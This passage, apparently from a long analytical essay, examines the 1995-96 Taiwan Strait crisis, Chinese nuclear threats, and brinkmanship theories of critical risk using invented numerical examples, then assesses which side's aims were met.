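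The claim about the Americans was also weaker than it sounded, because people in almost any country would care more about one of their own largest cities than about a foreign one. The United States had nevertheless spent the Cold War promising to defend foreign cities against the Soviet Union, which could have destroyed every large city in America. Those promises depended on making an opponent unsure of what Washington would do, and they didn't require anyone to believe that Americans cared as much about Berlin as about Chicago.

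### The threats of the 1950s

The officer was recalling real events. In Kulacki's account of the Taiwan crisis that began in 1954, President Eisenhower asked Chiang Kai-shek to agree to a nuclear attack on the mainland, and Chiang did. The Joint Chiefs chose the targets and put weapons in place. Eisenhower's diplomats and security advisers accepted that he would have to use them if Chinese forces seemed to be preparing to attack Taiwan or the nearby Pescadores islands. Vice President Nixon and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles made the nuclear threat in public, and Eisenhower reinforced it. Thomas Schelling, a leading theorist of nuclear strategy, thought this was the only time since 1945 that the United States "really might have used nuclear weapons."

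Historians usually count two Taiwan crises in the 1950s, in 1954–55 and 1958. The third threat in Gellman's version is presumably the Eisenhower administration's hints about using nuclear weapons to end the Korean War.

The officer assumed that these threats had worked because China could not hit back. American officials at the time also thought the threats had worked. Kulacki disputes this because he thinks Mao was not planning to attack Taiwan. He argues that one of Mao's main purposes in 1954 was to force the United States to negotiate, and negotiations did take place. In Kulacki's account, they gave Eisenhower time to understand what China wanted, so he ruled out using nuclear weapons when the fighting flared up again in 1958. Kulacki adds that Eisenhower underestimated the risk of Soviet retaliation.

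If Kulacki is right, China resisted nuclear threats before it had any nuclear weapons, and its missiles changed less than the officer supposed. The missiles could still have made China's leaders more confident. Kulacki expects that China's present ability to retaliate would strengthen its resistance to any new American threats.

Washington was also not preparing to make the threat that the officer ruled out. According to *General Zhu and Chinese Nuclear Preemption* (Blair, 2005), the United States took China out of its nuclear war plan in 1981, after the two countries established diplomatic relations, and did not put it back until January 1998. The plan then included several limited options against China, each using between 2 and 120 weapons. An American president could have ordered a nuclear strike in 1996 without such a plan, but the Pentagon would have had to improvise.

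### Could China have hit Los Angeles?

By RAND and CIA counts, China had between seven and about 20 land-based missiles that could reach the continental United States in the mid-to-late 1990s. In 2005, Blair still put the number at a "dozen or so". Even seven would have been enough to destroy Los Angeles. It is harder to say how quickly China could have launched the missiles, and whether they would have survived long enough to be launched.

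China's missiles were slow to prepare for launch. *The China Problem*, an October 1995 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, described a modest force of liquid-fueled missiles that China was working to replace with solid-fueled ones, which are more reliable and quicker to launch. Paul Dibb, an Australian defense specialist, predicted in the same article that within a few years China would have up to 70 of the new missiles, each carrying several warheads. Blair's count a decade later shows that this prediction was far off.

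China also kept its warheads apart from its missiles, which a Cold War planner would have thought careless because it invited the enemy to strike first. *The Minimum Means of Reprisal* attributes the choice to Chinese leaders worrying less about a surprise attack than about losing control of weapons that were ready to fire. Blair traces the policy to Mao, who thought that a handful of bombs able to reach an attacker's cities would deter an attack, and that building more would draw China into an expensive arms race. Along with this policy, China pledged no first use to reassure other countries that it would not launch a surprise attack.

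A force of this kind was badly suited to a first strike. As Blair points out, the Americans constantly watched the launch sites. They would probably have seen China attaching warheads to its missiles, and could have destroyed the missiles before they were ready. A Chinese government that seriously prepared to attack Los Angeles over a conventional war would have invited an attack on its entire nuclear force. Speed mattered much less for retaliation, because China could still launch any missile that survived, even if preparing it took hours or days.

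This supports Freeman's later version of the remark, because only that version fits the weapons China had. But "we can hit back" was also too confident, since by RAND's estimates China did not have a dependable second-strike force. It would have been more accurate for the officer to say that no American president could be sure China would not hit back. Whether that uncertainty would have deterred Washington depends on how much risk of losing a city an American president would have accepted for Taiwan.

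### Did the remark change any American decision?

The White House had known of the remark for about nine weeks when it decided to send the carriers, so even if officials took it as a threat to Los Angeles, it did not stop them. Ross gathered reasons from the people involved for sending the ships and for keeping them out of the strait, and none of those reasons involved nuclear weapons. Once the carriers were on their way, the National Security Council worked with the Pentagon on scenarios for combat with Chinese forces, although it did not expect any fighting. Perry boasted that the United States had the "best damn navy in the world."

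Officials seldom admit that they were frightened, so their silence does not settle whether they were. Fear of escalation could have influenced what they chose not to do. The best evidence for this is that Clinton insisted, at his briefing in late February, on avoiding any use of nuclear weapons. But he would have known that China had nuclear missiles without hearing it from Freeman, so even if the missiles made him more careful, Freeman's remark may not have.

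The events of March also did not force Clinton to decide whether to risk Los Angeles to defend Taipei. The administration did not think China was going to attack Taiwan, and it sent the carriers to waters where they were unlikely to meet Chinese forces. A president can take that step without being willing to lose a city. The decision shows that the remark did not stop Washington from responding, but we can't infer from it what Clinton would have done if China had invaded.

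Freeman's warnings were part of the reason the CIA set up its task force on the crisis in January. The warning about a plan for 30 days of missile strikes probably mattered more than the one about Los Angeles, but even it met with skepticism. A senior official told Tyler that the administration had no "credible evidence" that China was considering an attack. Some of the specialists at Lake's meeting wondered whether Freeman was being too alarmist, since Lee's party had just lost seats and Lee seemed to be moderating his behavior. Kenneth Lieberthal of the University of Michigan, who had also been to China recently, believed that Beijing had not decided to use force and would regard having to do so as a failure.

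In public the warnings backfired, at least with some Americans. Simon told the Senate that China should not think the United States would "sit idly by," and that Washington had been wrong in the 1970s not to recognize Taiwan and China as separate countries. The *Times* guessed in an editorial that the warnings might be "nine-tenths diplomatic bluff" and urged the government to reject military bullying. The editorial did not mention Los Angeles. The remark about the city became famous later, when people were looking for a phrase to sum up the crisis.

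The officers wrongly predicted that there would be no American military response, while Freeman correctly predicted one. In his later version, they made a narrower prediction, that Washington would not threaten China with nuclear weapons. This came true, but the United States had two carrier groups to send and did not need to make a nuclear threat.

### General Zhu's statement of 2005

In July 2005 another Chinese general said openly what many Americans thought Xiong had said. Major General Zhu Chenghu, a dean at China's National Defense University, told foreign correspondents that if the Americans fired missiles and guided weapons at targets on Chinese territory, "we will have to respond with nuclear weapons." According to Richard Halloran's report in the Taipei Times (2005), Zhu added that the Chinese would prepare for the destruction of every city east of Xi'an, which includes most of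 the country's large cities, and that the Americans would have to be prepared to lose hundreds of theirs.

Danny Gittings of the *Wall Street Journal*, who was there, gave Zhu a chance to back down by suggesting that he meant only an American attack on the mainland. Zhu replied that a conventional attack on a Chinese ship or aircraft would be enough. When another reporter reminded him of China's no-first-use policy, he said that China could change the policy and that it applied only to conflicts with countries that had no nuclear weapons.

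Halloran regarded this as a repetition of Xiong's warning, and both statements do express a willingness to sacrifice cities. But Zhu was describing a nuclear response to conventional weapons, while in Freeman's later account the officer was describing a nuclear response to nuclear weapons. The two statements are alike only if one relies on Tyler's version. Zhu was also exaggerating, since China had far too few long-range missiles to destroy hundreds of American cities. Blair expected it to have no more than about 100 deliverable long-range weapons even ten years later.

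Zhu had said he was giving a personal opinion, and the Foreign Ministry confirmed this just after he spoke. It had been slower in January 1996, when a spokesman told Tyler that he was waiting for word from his superiors on reports of a plan to attack Taiwan. Halloran found the quick response suspicious because the ministry had arranged the briefing and he believed that no serving Chinese officer made policy statements without permission. But StrategyPage's *China* (2005) reported that the uproar, which included a rebuke from the State Department, seemed to have gotten Zhu into trouble at home. This is weak evidence that he had spoken without permission, since StrategyPage is a military news site and offers it only as an impression.

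Admiral Dennis Blair, who had commanded American forces in the Pacific, suspected that Chinese leaders saw some use in having "a mad dog in your closet" to scare opponents. A government can disown such a person and still benefit from the fear he causes. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who ran a research institute in Washington, doubted that Zhu or his government had planned anything of the kind, and thought Zhu was following an argument to its logical conclusion.

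Blair's reconstruction of the argument starts with China's promise to do whatever was necessary to keep Taiwan. American conventional forces were so much better that China would probably lose a war over the island quickly, and would then have to accept the loss of Taiwan or use nuclear weapons first. China might therefore be unable to keep both this promise and its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Russia had faced a similar problem and dropped its own no-first-use policy in 1993, but it had about as many nuclear weapons as the United States. If China struck first, the United States could destroy it completely and still have thousands of warheads left.

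Blair thought this made Zhu's scenario suicidal, and he found it hard to believe that so capable an officer would recommend it. He thought Zhu was more likely to be worried that China's leaders would use nuclear weapons in desperation after a defeat. To prevent that, he proposed that China keep its no-first-use policy and build an army, navy and air force able to fight the Americans to a draw over Taiwan.

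## How could caring more make up for weaker forces?

Bruce Blair thought it would be suicidal for China to use nuclear weapons first, and a threat to commit suicide is hard to believe. The same problem arises between any two states that can destroy each other. In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, Robert Powell (2003) asked why the two threats don't cancel out. If each state can do the other more harm in a war than anything in dispute is worth, neither would seem able to put pressure on the other.

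### A competition in risk-taking

Thomas Schelling worked out an answer in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). A government can do something that makes nuclear war a little more likely, in a way neither side fully controls, and let its opponent decide whether to live with the danger. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. It is easier to believe than a threat to start a nuclear war on purpose, because the government making it accepts only some risk of disaster.

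In March 1996, for example, a Chinese missile aimed at the sea off Kaohsiung could have gone astray and sunk a freighter, or a submarine captain could have misread the movements of an American carrier in the strait. Either accident might have led to a war that the leaders didn't want. President Kennedy had this worry during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when a navigational error took an American spy plane over the Soviet Union. Robert Jervis quotes his reaction in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988): "There is always some so-and-so who doesn't get the word."

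Schelling described a crisis of this kind as a competition in risk-taking, also known as brinkmanship. At each stage, a government can give way or hold on at slightly greater risk, hoping that its opponent finds the danger too great first. Neither side has to be reckless, a point Powell thinks people often misunderstand. Leaders may hate running the risk but hate backing down more. He cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who found that leading officials in the Cuban missile crisis believed nuclear war could come without anyone deliberately starting it. They accepted some risk of that and consciously used it to limit what the Soviets could do.

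According to Powell, a contest of resolve requires an outcome that both sides consider worse than giving in, and each side must be able to make that outcome more likely. A weaker state with no prospect of winning a war can still compete if it will tolerate the danger for longer than its opponent.

### How much risk is worth running?

Suppose a government must either yield or stand firm. Count yielding as zero. Let V be what the government would gain by winning, and C what it would lose in a war. If it stands firm, there is a probability p that the crisis ends in war, and otherwise its opponent gives way. On average, standing firm is worth

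(1 − p)V − pC

and this is better than yielding as long as

p < V/(V + C).

The fraction on the right is the government's critical risk, the highest probability of disaster at which it still prefers standing firm to yielding. Dividing the top and bottom by V gives 1/(1 + C/V), so the critical risk depends only on the ratio of the possible loss to the stake. A state with a small stake and little to lose can have the same critical risk as a state with a large stake and a lot to lose.

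The weaker state outlasts the stronger one if its critical risk is higher. This happens when V/C is larger for the weaker state than for the stronger one, or, rearranged, when

V(weaker)/V(stronger) > C(weaker)/C(stronger).

The weaker state therefore has to care enough more about the outcome to outweigh the extra damage it would suffer. If it would suffer four times as much damage as its rival, it has to care more than four times as much.

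The numbers below are invented.

| | Stake (V) | Cost of war (C) | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 80 | 400 | 17% |
| United States | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| United States, with less damage | 10 | 25 | 29% |
| United States, with a higher stake | 30 | 100 | 23% |

At first China's stake is eight times the American stake, but war would do it only four times as much damage. If the danger of war climbs steadily, the United States yields at 9 percent, while China would hold on until 17 percent. If the United States could destroy or intercept most of China's missiles and so cut its own damage from 100 to 25, its limit would rise to 29 percent and China would yield first. Raising the American stake from 10 to 30 would also reverse the result. The two limits would be equal if American damage fell to 50 or the American stake rose to 20, because halving the damage has the same effect as doubling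 the stake.

Resolve in this calculation depends on capability as well as on stakes. A state that can protect its cities will accept more risk, so it becomes more resolute even if it cares no more about the issue. The claim that resolve outweighed capability in 1996 therefore means that China's higher stakes outweighed the heavier damage it would have suffered.

Powell's slightly fuller formula counts the loss from submitting separately from the gain from winning. If w is the gain from winning, s the loss from submitting and d the loss from disaster, a state's resolve is (w + s)/(w + d). When s is zero, this is the same as V/(V + C). The extra term matters for the United States in 1996 because Ross thinks Washington was mainly protecting its reputation in Asia. Suppose the Americans would gain 10 by winning, lose 10 in reputation by submitting, and lose 100 in a war. Their limit would be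 20/110, or 18 percent, which is just above China's. Damage to its reputation can thus decide the contest even if the stronger state cares little about the territory.

### Uncertainty and bluffing

If both governments knew the numbers in the table, there would be no crisis. The Americans would see that they were going to give way at 9 percent, so they would do better to give way at once and run no risk. Powell shows that this holds whenever both sides know which of them is more resolute, even if neither knows the exact limits. He compares brinkmanship to an auction in which the bidders offer risk instead of money. The higher bidder wins, but both sides bear the risk reached when the lower bidder drops out. Nobody who was sure of losing would bid, so a crisis occurs only if there is doubt about who will hold out longer.

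Governments also stay well below their limits because they are unsure of the other side's. In one of Powell's examples, each side thinks there is an even chance that the other's limit is 10 percent or less. A state whose own limit is 10 percent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 percent. It would accept 10 percent if that were sure to bring victory, but holding on a little longer only makes victory somewhat more likely. So a historian can't use the point at which a government stopped to infer how much risk it would have accepted.

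Reputation also affects the result. In the model, a state presses harder if its opponent thinks it is tough, and less hard if it thinks its opponent is tough. A state with a lower limit can therefore win if it has a tougher reputation. This gives every government a reason to exaggerate its resolve, including China's, whose officers talked to Freeman of sacrificing "entire cities."

Daniel Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), first given as a lecture in 1959, considers a government whose threat is implausible because carrying it out would be irrational or do the government too much harm. It lists four ways around this. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he would lose by backing down, make his victim unsure what would be rational, or appear to be irrational himself. Admiral Blair suspected Beijing of the last when he spoke of a "mad dog in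 your closet." The hundred or so journalists aboard the *Independence* were something like a forfeit, because they would have reported any retreat. In Powell's formula, a forfeit makes submitting worse for the side that put it up.

Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment* that even nations that sincerely threaten war sometimes change their minds when the moment comes. He thought that many territories are not worth a war, but that people expect a country to defend its homeland without recalculating whether it is worth one. Beijing insisted that Taiwan is part of China partly to make others expect it to defend the island as homeland. Washington could not easily create the same expectation about an island whose government it did not recognize.

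The formula also treats a state as a single decision-maker. The political scientist Rose McDermott and a coauthor argue that leaders differ in their tolerance for risk, emotional self-control and resilience, so two presidents with the same stakes and the same forces might stop escalating at different points. These differences make the formula less useful for predicting what a particular leader will do. They also add to an opponent's uncertainty, making it easier to misjudge who will give way.

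Uncertainty makes some military advantages dangerous to the state that has them. Powell added missile defense to his model by multiplying the harm from a disaster by the share of the attack that would get through. In the invented example, a defense that stopped half the damage would raise the American limit to China's 17 percent, and neither side would have good reason to expect the other to yield first. Powell found that as a defense improves, the United States presses harder and the chance of a nuclear attack on it rises, falling below its original level only once the defense is almost flawless. He stresses that this can happen without American overconfidence, because the Americans run more risk after correctly judging that an attack would do them less harm.

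Powell expects the balance of resolve to be clear when the survival of a small nuclear state's regime is at stake, because its leaders will generally run more risk to stay in power than the United States will run to remove them. Nuclear weapons would therefore protect such a regime from an American attempt to overthrow it. Over lesser issues, it is harder to know who is more resolute. The Taiwan crisis belongs with these harder cases because nobody in Washington proposed to overthrow the Chinese government in 1996, even if Chinese leaders feared that losing the island would hurt them at home.

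### Fighting below the nuclear level

The calculation so far includes only retreat or catastrophe as outcomes. Governments can also fight a limited war, which the state with stronger conventional forces would probably win.

If China had tried to blockade Taiwan in 1996 and the US Navy had broken the blockade without using nuclear weapons, China would have had to accept defeat or escalate, because it could not have won by waiting for the Americans to lose their nerve. Blair thought this choice might drive China's leaders to desperation. Conventional strength can shift the burden of escalating onto the weaker side. That side can still threaten to escalate, but it knows that it would be the one to turn a limited war into a nuclear one.

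Powell acknowledged this gap in a footnote. In his 2003 model, risk grows as the crisis goes on, and a state can decide only when to quit. A state that expected to win at the current level of fighting would want to keep the risk down, and could try to. Powell thought that adding this to the model might explain "escalation dominance", the Cold War idea that a state benefits from being stronger at each level of violence.

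### Jervis's case that superiority matters little

Jervis argued in *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter* (1979) that once both sides have second-strike forces, a military advantage no longer assures victory. In a 1988 article, he explained that what matters is "mutual kill", the fact that neither side would escape, rather than the overkill strategists often discuss. Britain and France came out of the Second World War worse off than they went in, but better off than if they had let the Nazis win, so it made sense for them to fight. Jervis thought no country could say the same after an all-out nuclear war, because any concession that would have avoided the war would have been better.

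American officials had nevertheless tried to measure which side would come out ahead. In 1968 Harold Brown, then secretary of the Air Force, worried that the Soviets might not be deterred if they could recover several times faster than the United States. Jervis called this thinking "remarkably apolitical" because it ignores what the war would be about and whether the less damaged side would still regret fighting it.

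In terms of critical risk, Jervis was saying that the loss, C, is enormous for both sides and that the difference between their losses hardly matters. If China and the United States in the example would each lose 400, China's limit would be 17 percent and the American limit 2.4 percent. Cutting the American loss by a quarter would raise the American limit only to 3.2 percent. The stakes would therefore decide the contest in favor of the side that cared more.

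The arithmetic does not prove Jervis right, however. If the stakes were equal, a state that expected to lose 300 would still have a higher limit than one that expected to lose 400, however terrible both losses were. Jervis's argument also requires leaders to see no meaningful difference between one ruined society and another. That is plausible when both sides would lose most of their cities, but it is a claim about how leaders think, which the size of the losses cannot establish.

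The political scientist Matthew Kroenig accepts that crises are contests in risk-taking, but he disagrees with Jervis about whether nuclear superiority makes the expected cost of nuclear war different enough for the two sides to affect who wins. *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* (Preble and Ruiz, 2026) summarizes Kroenig's theory and rejects it. He holds that the expected cost varies a good deal and depends heavily on the nuclear balance, and that a state with less to lose will run more risk.

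Preble and Ruiz object that Kroenig contradicts himself by recommending attacks on weapons while measuring the harm of war in deaths. This objection is weak, since a state that destroys its enemy's missiles reduces the number of its own people who will die. Their argument that a force able to retaliate is enough to deter an attack is more persuasive, but they apply it only to attacks on a state's own homeland. They concede that promises to protect other countries are much harder to make credible, and their question of whether the United States would really trade "Honolulu for Taipei" describes the problem it faced in 1996.

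Jervis's argument is also a doubtful fit for the China of 1996, because he was writing about two superpowers with thousands of warheads each, while China had no dependable second-strike force. A more modest version of the argument would still apply. McGeorge Bundy, formerly Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in 1969 that a decision that brought even one bomb down on one city would be a "catastrophic blunder." If a president agreed, China's deterrent would work as long as one missile could survive an American first strike.

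By the earlier estimates, an American first strike would have left a chance of about 5 to 15 percent that at least one land-based missile survived. Suppose the loss of 100 in the example stands for the destruction of a city. The expected loss after a first strike would then be only 5 to 15, and the American limit would be between 40 and 67 percent. This is the best numerical case for American superiority in 1996, but it depends on good intelligence, on China's submarine being in port, and on a president who would strike first. Clinton wanted to avoid using nuclear weapons, so he would hardly have seen a first strike as an easy way to limit the damage, and for him the loss from war would have been much higher than 15.

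Jervis thought that any fighting might escalate to nuclear war, so a state cannot confidently use a local advantage in conventional forces to push an opponent out of a place where the opponent has strong interests. For the same reason, he expected both sides in a crisis to make concessions, as he thought Kennedy had over Cuba.

### Powell's trade-off between power and risk

Standard accounts of brinkmanship gave conventional forces almost no role. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, thought this was largely an assumption that did not fit some real crises. In those crises, bringing more military power to bear also raised the risk of escalation, and Powell built a model around the trade-off leaders faced.

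In a made-up example far simpler than Powell's model, a state has a stake of 10 and would lose 100 in a nuclear war. It can send a small force, with a 40 percent chance of prevailing and a 1 percent risk of nuclear war, or a large force, with an 80 percent chance of prevailing and a 5 percent risk.

| | Small force | Large force |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war would cost 100 | 0.99 × 0.4 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 3.0 | 0.95 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 2.6 |
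| Nuclear war would cost 25 | 0.99 × 0.4 × 10 − 0.01 × 25 = 3.7 | 0.95 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.05 × 25 = 6.4 |

If the state would suffer 100 units of damage in a nuclear war, it does better to send the small force, even though the large one is twice as likely to win. If the state could cut that damage to 25, it should send the large force. Nuclear superiority could therefore matter indirectly, by letting a state use more of its conventional strength.

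One of Powell's main results is that the more likely the balance of resolve is to favor the defender, the less military power the challenger uses. This makes sense because a determined defender is more likely to respond to a large force by raising the risk than by giving up. A weak but determined state could therefore gain a good deal before any fighting started, because its opponent had left most of its forces at home.

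Powell also used the model to explain the stability-instability paradox. If using more force steeply raises the risk of nuclear war, serious fighting becomes less likely but minor violence becomes more likely. States keep their operations small because large ones are too dangerous, which makes small operations safer to start.

The model assumes that a state can raise the risk of nuclear war in a way its opponent can see and believe. But a government might falsely claim to have put its missiles on hair-trigger alert. Ship and troop movements are harder to fake, so *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, a 2025 article in *International Organization*, models conventional conflicts that could escalate to a nuclear exchange by accident. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a threat of limited conventional success can sway a nuclear-armed opponent, but that the coercing state needs an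 operation that would work militarily without escalating further than it wants. Even a state with a strong navy may have no such operation available.

### Predictions for a crisis like 1996

| Theory | Assumption about 1996 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Critical risk, with stakes decisive | China's lead in stakes was greater than its disadvantage in damage | Washington yields first as the danger grows |
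| Critical risk, with superiority decisive (Kroenig) | The United States could keep its own losses low | Beijing yields first as the danger grows |
| Jervis | Even a few surviving missiles would make war unacceptable | Both sides stay away from the brink and make concessions |
| Powell (2015) | More force would bring more risk | Each side uses less force than it could, especially against an opponent it thinks is determined |

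The first two predictions apply only if the danger keeps growing, and in March 1996 both governments kept it small. If the risk of nuclear war stayed at, say, 1 percent, it was below every limit in the invented example, and both sides could have carried on without yielding until the exercises ended.

Both sides' behavior fits Jervis and Powell better. The Americans gave up some power for safety by keeping their carriers out of the strait. But this is only modest evidence for Powell's theory, because American officials did not expect an attack on Taiwan and had little use for a larger force. China's restraint is even weaker evidence, because China lacked the ships for an invasion and would have held back whatever it thought about nuclear risk.

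The theory that uncertainty causes crises fits this case better, since Chinese leaders had misjudged how Washington would respond. Their mistake also matches a finding by Alexander George and Richard Smoke, cited by Jervis, that states rarely challenge a deterrent threat unless they believe they can calculate and control the risks.

The predictions differ most over concessions. If high stakes decided the outcome, Washington should have made concessions on Taiwan's status despite its stronger forces. If military superiority decided it, Beijing should have dropped its demands. If Jervis was right, both should have given something up, and China should have done better than its weaker forces would suggest.

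## Who got what they wanted?

Each theory of brinkmanship predicts that someone will make concessions, so testing the theories means working out who conceded what. The answer depends on which aims one counts. The aims the governments held before March 1996 are the safest to use, because nobody could yet have adjusted them to fit the result.

### What each government was after

Gunness and Saunders list three Chinese goals. China wanted the United States to end what it saw as tacit support for independence and return to its one-China policy. It wanted Taiwan to stop trying to redefine its status and expand its international role. It also wanted to weaken support in Taiwan for Lee Teng-hui and independence. Chinese diplomats had turned the first goal into specific demands, chiefly a fourth communiqué and an end to visits by Taiwan's leaders.

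Clinton's advisers set out the American aims in a memo of July 29, 1995, since released by the Clinton Presidential Library. Anthony Lake and Laura Tyson, Clinton's chief economic adviser, wanted to rebuild support at home for the one-China policy, keep relations with Beijing from getting worse, and take control of Taiwan policy back from Congress. They were ready to reassure China, but not to give a clear promise of no more visits, even if Beijing would accept nothing less.

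A paper attached to the memo also mentions America's reputation. Its drafters feared that if China attacked Taiwan and the United States did nothing, governments in Southeast Asia and elsewhere would get "a devastating message." Ross's claim that Washington sent the carriers to protect its reputation rests heavily on what officials said afterward, so a similar worry from seven months earlier supports his case. But the drafters were writing about an attack, and they also worried that defending Taiwan would strain America's alliances, because Japan and South Korea might not want to risk their relations with China.

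| Aim | Result |
|---|---|
| China: a fourth communiqué | Not achieved |
| China: no more visits by Taiwan's leaders | No promise, but much stricter limits |
| China: a public American stand against independence | Partly achieved in 1997 and 1998, in speech only |
| China: an end to Lee's campaign for higher status | A pause in 1996, then a bolder claim in 1999 |
| China: less support for Lee and for independence | Lee won easily; the pro-independence party did badly, then won in 2000 |
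| United States: a reputation for standing by its partners | Largely achieved |
| United States: better relations with Beijing | Achieved by 1997, after getting much worse |
| United States: control of Taiwan policy | Partly achieved |

### Visits and the communiqué

China did not get a written American statement of the assurances it wanted on Taiwan at either the 1997 or the 1998 summit. It did not get a ban on visits either. On July 31, 1995, Clinton had approved a policy that Lake and Tyson called "restrictive but not preclusive," under which visits would be rare, private and decided case by case. Internally, they defined a private visit as one for events in the visitor's own life, such as a reunion, a family gathering or medical treatment, and they did not want the Chinese to know this definition.

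Washington kept the same policy on transit visits by Taiwan's leaders after March 1996 but applied it more strictly. In January 1996, by Ross's account, it had approved a trip on which Taiwan's vice president would spend two nights in San Francisco and Miami on the way to Haiti and another in Los Angeles on the way back. A year later it made the next vice president, Lien Chan, agree to hold no public events during a stopover. When his spokesman met reporters at the Los Angeles airport, the White House made Lien cut his visit short. When Lee passed through Hawaii in September 1997, American officials told him not to arrange meetings with the state government.

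Lake and Tyson had thought there was an "excellent chance" that Lee would try to return in 1996, perhaps for the Atlanta Olympics. After his election, Lee said he had no plans to visit the United States. For a few years, China got much of the practical benefit of a ban without the promise it had asked for.

### The three no's

In 1995 Washington refused to hold a summit until Beijing dropped the subject of Taiwan, but it made no such demand before Jiang Zemin's state visit in October 1997. Clinton privately assured Jiang that the United States did not support independence for Taiwan, a two-China policy, or Taiwan's membership in the United Nations and other bodies that require sovereignty. His officials then repeated this in public, which Ross calls the first time the American government had said publicly and explicitly that it did not support independence. In an October 1998 report on the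 dispute, however, Robert Sutter of the Congressional Research Service dates such statements by officials to at least 1996.

Beijing next wanted the president to say this himself, in China. It allowed Clinton to give an unedited speech on Chinese television and agreed that the two countries would stop targeting each other with nuclear missiles. Clinton made the statement on June 30, 1998, at a discussion in a Shanghai library, transcribed in the Public Papers of the Presidents as *Remarks in a Roundtable Discussion on Shaping China for the 21st Century* (1998). Wu Xinbo, a professor at Fudan University, told him that many Chinese feared the United States wanted to contain their country, but that American policy had changed greatly since 1996. Clinton replied that the United States did not support independence for Taiwan, did not support treating the island and the mainland as two countries,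 and did not think Taiwan should join any organization that requires statehood. These became known as the three no's. Clinton also said that any settlement had to be peaceful, and called American policy "consistent."

People in Washington went on to have the same argument as Wu and Clinton about whether anything had changed. Stephen Yates of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, objected in *Clinton Statement Undermines Taiwan* (1998) that the three no's had always been Beijing's policy. Taiwan's government complained that they went beyond the three communiqués. Within weeks, both houses of Congress had passed resolutions reaffirming support for Taiwan. The administration's defenders said that the statement repeated old policy and that sending the carriers in 1996 had already balanced it.

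Clinton's confidential letter to Jiang of August 1, 1995, supports the administration on the wording.

| | Letter to Jiang, August 1995 | Shanghai, June 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Will "resist" calls for it | Does not support it |
| Two Chinas, or one China and one Taiwan | Will "resist" calls for such a policy | Does not support it |
| International bodies | Will "resist" calls for separate UN admission | Opposes membership in any body that requires statehood |
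| Audience | Jiang | Anyone |

Only the third point became broader. Ross, following the journalist James Mann, reports that Clinton "opposed" independence in the letter and that the administration had softened this to "does not support" by 1997. The released text does not bear this out, because the letter's position of resisting calls for an independent Taiwan is already close to not supporting one. Ross also says that Clinton promised Jiang in October 1995 to oppose independence, but he may be paraphrasing.

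The main change was therefore that Clinton made the promise in public, which had some value to Beijing. A private letter did little to discourage Lee, who could keep telling voters that the Americans were behind him. It also left the next president free to ignore the promise, since nobody outside the two governments would notice. But Clinton's answer at a library was much less binding than a communiqué. In April 2001 President George W. Bush said he would do "whatever it took" to help Taiwan defend itself, and his officials then had to explain that policy had not changed.

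### Lee's statement of 1999

In July 1999 Lee described relations between Taiwan and the mainland as a "special state-to-state relationship." His aides said Taiwan could no longer accept the one-China formula. Beijing canceled a meeting between senior negotiators, held large exercises in Fujian, and repeatedly flew military aircraft across the middle of the strait.

This time Washington sided mostly with Beijing. Clinton telephoned Jiang to reaffirm the one-China policy and postponed a Pentagon mission to Taiwan on arms sales. The State Department blamed Lee for the suspension of talks and said it expected him to clarify what he meant. When Clinton met Jiang in September, Clinton said Lee had made things harder for both countries, but he also warned against using force.

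This is better evidence than the three no's that China had gained something, because the Americans put pressure on Taiwan even though this did them some political harm. Ross says they were worried about renewed tension. They had given Lee his visa four years earlier without expecting a crisis, and remembering 1996 probably made them more careful. But they applied the pressure only after Lee had made his statement. Neither China's missiles nor Washington's assurances had stopped him from making a bolder claim than any he had made at Cornell.

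### Taiwan's voters

China had hoped to influence two elections. In December 1995 Lee's Nationalists kept their legislative majority by two seats, and Beijing was encouraged by the success of the New Party, which favored reunification. In March 1996 Lee won 5,813,699 votes, or 54.0 percent, and Peng Ming-min of the Democratic Progressive Party won 2,274,586, or 21.1 percent, according to Surf Wiki's *1996 Taiwanese presidential election*. The Clinton Presidential Library also gives Lee 54 percent. Ross gives him 52 percent, which is too low even as a share of all ballots cast, including spoiled ones (about 53 percent).

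Lee was cautious at first. Taiwan postponed a live-fire exercise on Matsu, an island group close to the mainland, and his foreign minister said Lee would make only trips that caused no trouble. But Taiwan soon resumed its campaign to join the United Nations, and its leaders went back to using stopovers for diplomacy.

The Democratic Progressives also became more careful about independence after their defeat. In 2000 their candidate, Chen Shui-bian, won the presidency. Ross takes his victory as a sign of resentment at Chinese threats, but also notes that Chen had to drop his support for independence to win. Voters could be angry with Beijing and still not want to provoke a war.

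The New Party, whose success in 1995 had pleased Beijing so much, had meanwhile become irrelevant. China's threats had made independence look more dangerous, but Ross reports that they also left people in Taiwan less willing than ever to consider unification. The Global Taiwan Institute cites university polls showing that support for unification has fallen since 1994 and that more people have come to see themselves as Taiwanese. The change in identity was already under way in 1992, so the missiles can't explain all of it.

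### America's reputation

Ross thinks the United States achieved its main aim. His Chinese interviewees told him that Beijing now had to assume the Americans would almost certainly fight if China attacked Taiwan, even if Taiwan had declared independence first. Chinese writers published similar views. Before the crisis, China's policy had been based on the threat to go to war if Taiwan declared independence. Afterwards, a few well-informed people in China began to ask whether it should go to war over a declaration at all, or look for a less damaging response.

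The reactions of Asian governments were harder to judge. They wanted American protection but did not want the Americans to drag them into a war over Taiwan, so most said little in public. Ross found evidence of general support in private. He attributes their confidence partly to a stronger American alliance with Japan.

Joseph Bosco, a former Pentagon official, is much more critical of the American response in *The 1995-96 Taiwan Strait Crisis* (2019). He says that China threatened the carriers with a "sea of fire" if they entered the strait, and that Washington then turned them around. This would have been a public humiliation, but it probably did not happen. American leaders had already agreed to keep the carriers out of the strait before Perry ordered them to sail. Ross looked into a similar report that Chinese submarines had forced the *Independence* to move 100 miles farther away. He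 traced it to an ill-informed Chinese-language newspaper in the United States, and American officials uniformly denied it.

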